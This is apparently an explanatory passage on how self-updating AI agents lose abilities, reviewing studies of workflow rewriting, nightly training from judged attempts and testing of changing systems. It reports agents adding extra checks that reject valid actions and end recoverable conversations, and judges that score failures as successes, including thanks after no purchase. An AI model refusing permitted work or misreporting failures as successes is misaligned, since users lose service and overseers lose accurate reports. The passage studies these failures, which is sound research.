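An agent may also change its workflow, the sequence of steps and prompts it follows for every task. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect older abilities. They built a workflow for simple customer-service tasks, then had a language model revise it repeatedly in response to failures on harder ones. In a protected version, the model also saw a summary of what had made the original workflow succeed.

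| Model revising the workflow | Tasks | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| | Complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | Simple | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| | Complex | 22.8% | 26.7% |

The unprotected workflows accumulated extra checks. Each check was a reasonable response to some failure, but together they began to reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual and to end conversations the agent could have recovered. Repeated rewriting degrades stored lessons in a similar way, although there the agent loses detail instead of adding safeguards.

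Yu and colleagues report similar erosion in agents that collect skills, retrain their weights or update a memory, but the evidence there is weaker. Protection improved the final scores by less than three points for skills and less than two for weights. Their tables compare protected and unprotected agents only after all the changes, so the gaps show how much protection helped, not how much the agents had forgotten. They do plot scores over time for one subject each, algebra for skills and anatomy for weights, and both decline as the agent moves on to other subjects.

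They explain all four kinds of erosion with one formula. If an agent is at its best on old tasks and takes a small step to improve on new ones, its loss on the old tasks rises by approximately

(η²/2) gᵀHg

where η is the step size, g is the gradient on the new tasks and H measures how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. In the two-weight network, starting from (1,1), g is (1,0) and every entry of H is 1, so the loss on task A rises by η²/2. As before, the damage depends on the overlap between the tasks. The derivation applies to weights. Workflows and notes are text, which has no gradient, so for them the formula is only an analogy.

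### A year of learning from users

The studies so far end after at most a few hundred tasks. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models for much longer. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 shopping requests a day on WebShop, and each night it trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. Its score on 50 held-out tasks started at about 13 out of 100.

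When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after seven days and 27 after 14. In a year-long test, the model also received the user's reaction before judging its attempts. Its average score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back near its starting level by day 14 and ended at 5. The only year-long run in which the judge had the true outcome finished at 61.

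The self-judging models also trained on second attempts at failed tasks, unlike the other models, which may explain part of the gap. Almost all the improvement came from learning the simple skill of completing a purchase instead of running out of steps, and models that scored near zero had stopped buying. The models hardly got better at choosing the right product.

Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model as the judge, which read only the user's request and reaction. The judge sometimes counted polite thanks as success. In one case, the agent bought nothing, the user thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, in which the agent had trained on one to three failures that the judge had scored as successes.

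A more cautious version first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the score with the true outcome. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp does not determine the cause. These runs had only about two lessons a day, but runs in an earlier two-week experiment had even fewer and kept their gains to the end.

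An agent that learns from users' reactions can't learn what the users don't know, even if it reads those reactions perfectly. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking, and often thanked it when it had not. About 80% of the lessons that the cautious judge accepted came from failures. Over 30 days, the share of tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%. It still fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, most of which came from a single domain.

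Across 97 two-week runs on WebShop, runs with more failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence because all the models start out equal. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or below. These results come from simulated users and very small models, and a larger model may judge itself more accurately.

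### Testing a system that will change

The usual way to approve an AI system is to test a fixed copy of it, as Cursor does with each version of Composer. A model that updates itself after every conversation will have changed by the time anyone reads its test results.

In the notation s(t+1) = U(s(t), experience), a test of a frozen copy measures the system's state s(t). The system's later behaviour also depends on the update rule U and on what it experiences next. In Kongsilp's study, a test on day 7 would have shown the self-judging model only seven points behind the model that learned from true outcomes, but a week later the gap was 36 points.

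Testing the same system at regular intervals would reveal such a decline. Researchers would then evaluate the system's whole trajectory rather than a single state, including how low its score falls and whether it recovers. This fits the view of Elelimy and colleagues that all of a continual learner's future experience counts as testing.

One run isn't enough to judge a continual-learning system. In the experiment with the judge that misread politeness, the five runs had the same initial model and update rule but differed in task order and chance events. Two ended at 55 and 57, and the other three ended near zero. No run scored near the average of 22.5, and a researcher who had run the system only once could have concluded either that it worked or that it was useless.

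A trajectory measured in one environment is also weak evidence about another. The model that held its score for a year learned from true outcomes, which deployed systems rarely have. A realistic evaluation would therefore use the kind of feedback the system will get in deployment, including wrong corrections and feedback from polite users.

### Measuring consistency between levels

None of the five studies measures consistency between levels of abstraction. Some existing tests come closer, including the STALE benchmark of outdated beliefs. Tablan and colleagues mention AgingBench, which separates several causes of decline in deployed agents, including failure to update whatever depends on a revised fact.

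A direct test could build on the CL-Bench database, because its designers know what is true at every level and exactly when it changes. At regular intervals, researchers would ask the agent for a related fact, rule and strategy. For example, they could ask where current electronics prices are, whether every product group keeps its current prices in its original price column, and which column the agent would use to total an electronics order. The following results are invented to illustrate such a test.

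| After question | Electronics prices are in | All groups use original column? | Column used for totals | Correct | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before the change | Old column | Yes | Old | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 25 | Old column | Yes | Old | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| 30 | New column | Yes | Old | 1 of 3 | No |
| 35 | New column | No | Old | 2 of 3 | No |
| 40 | New column | No | New | 3 of 3 | Yes |

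At question 25, the agent's beliefs are out of date but consistent. They conflict from question 30, when it learns the new fact, until its strategy changes ten questions later. If a learner were accumulating inconsistencies, there would be more and more changes that its strategy never caught up with.

The researchers would have to ask a temporary copy of the agent these questions, then discard it. Otherwise, the agent could bring the conflicting notes together while answering and repair them, as in McGuire's experiments on people. The researchers would also need a log of every update to tell whether a conflict came from a new fact, a rewritten rule or a deleted exception.

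Such a test would need many linked questions. With 100 independent constraints, if the true rate of broken constraints were 10%, researchers could measure it only to within about six percentage points, so they could easily miss a slow rise. The test would also have to run for much longer than 40 questions. This seems feasible for small models, since Kongsilp's 127 runs took about 1,300 hours of computing in total and included about 351,000 attempts at tasks.
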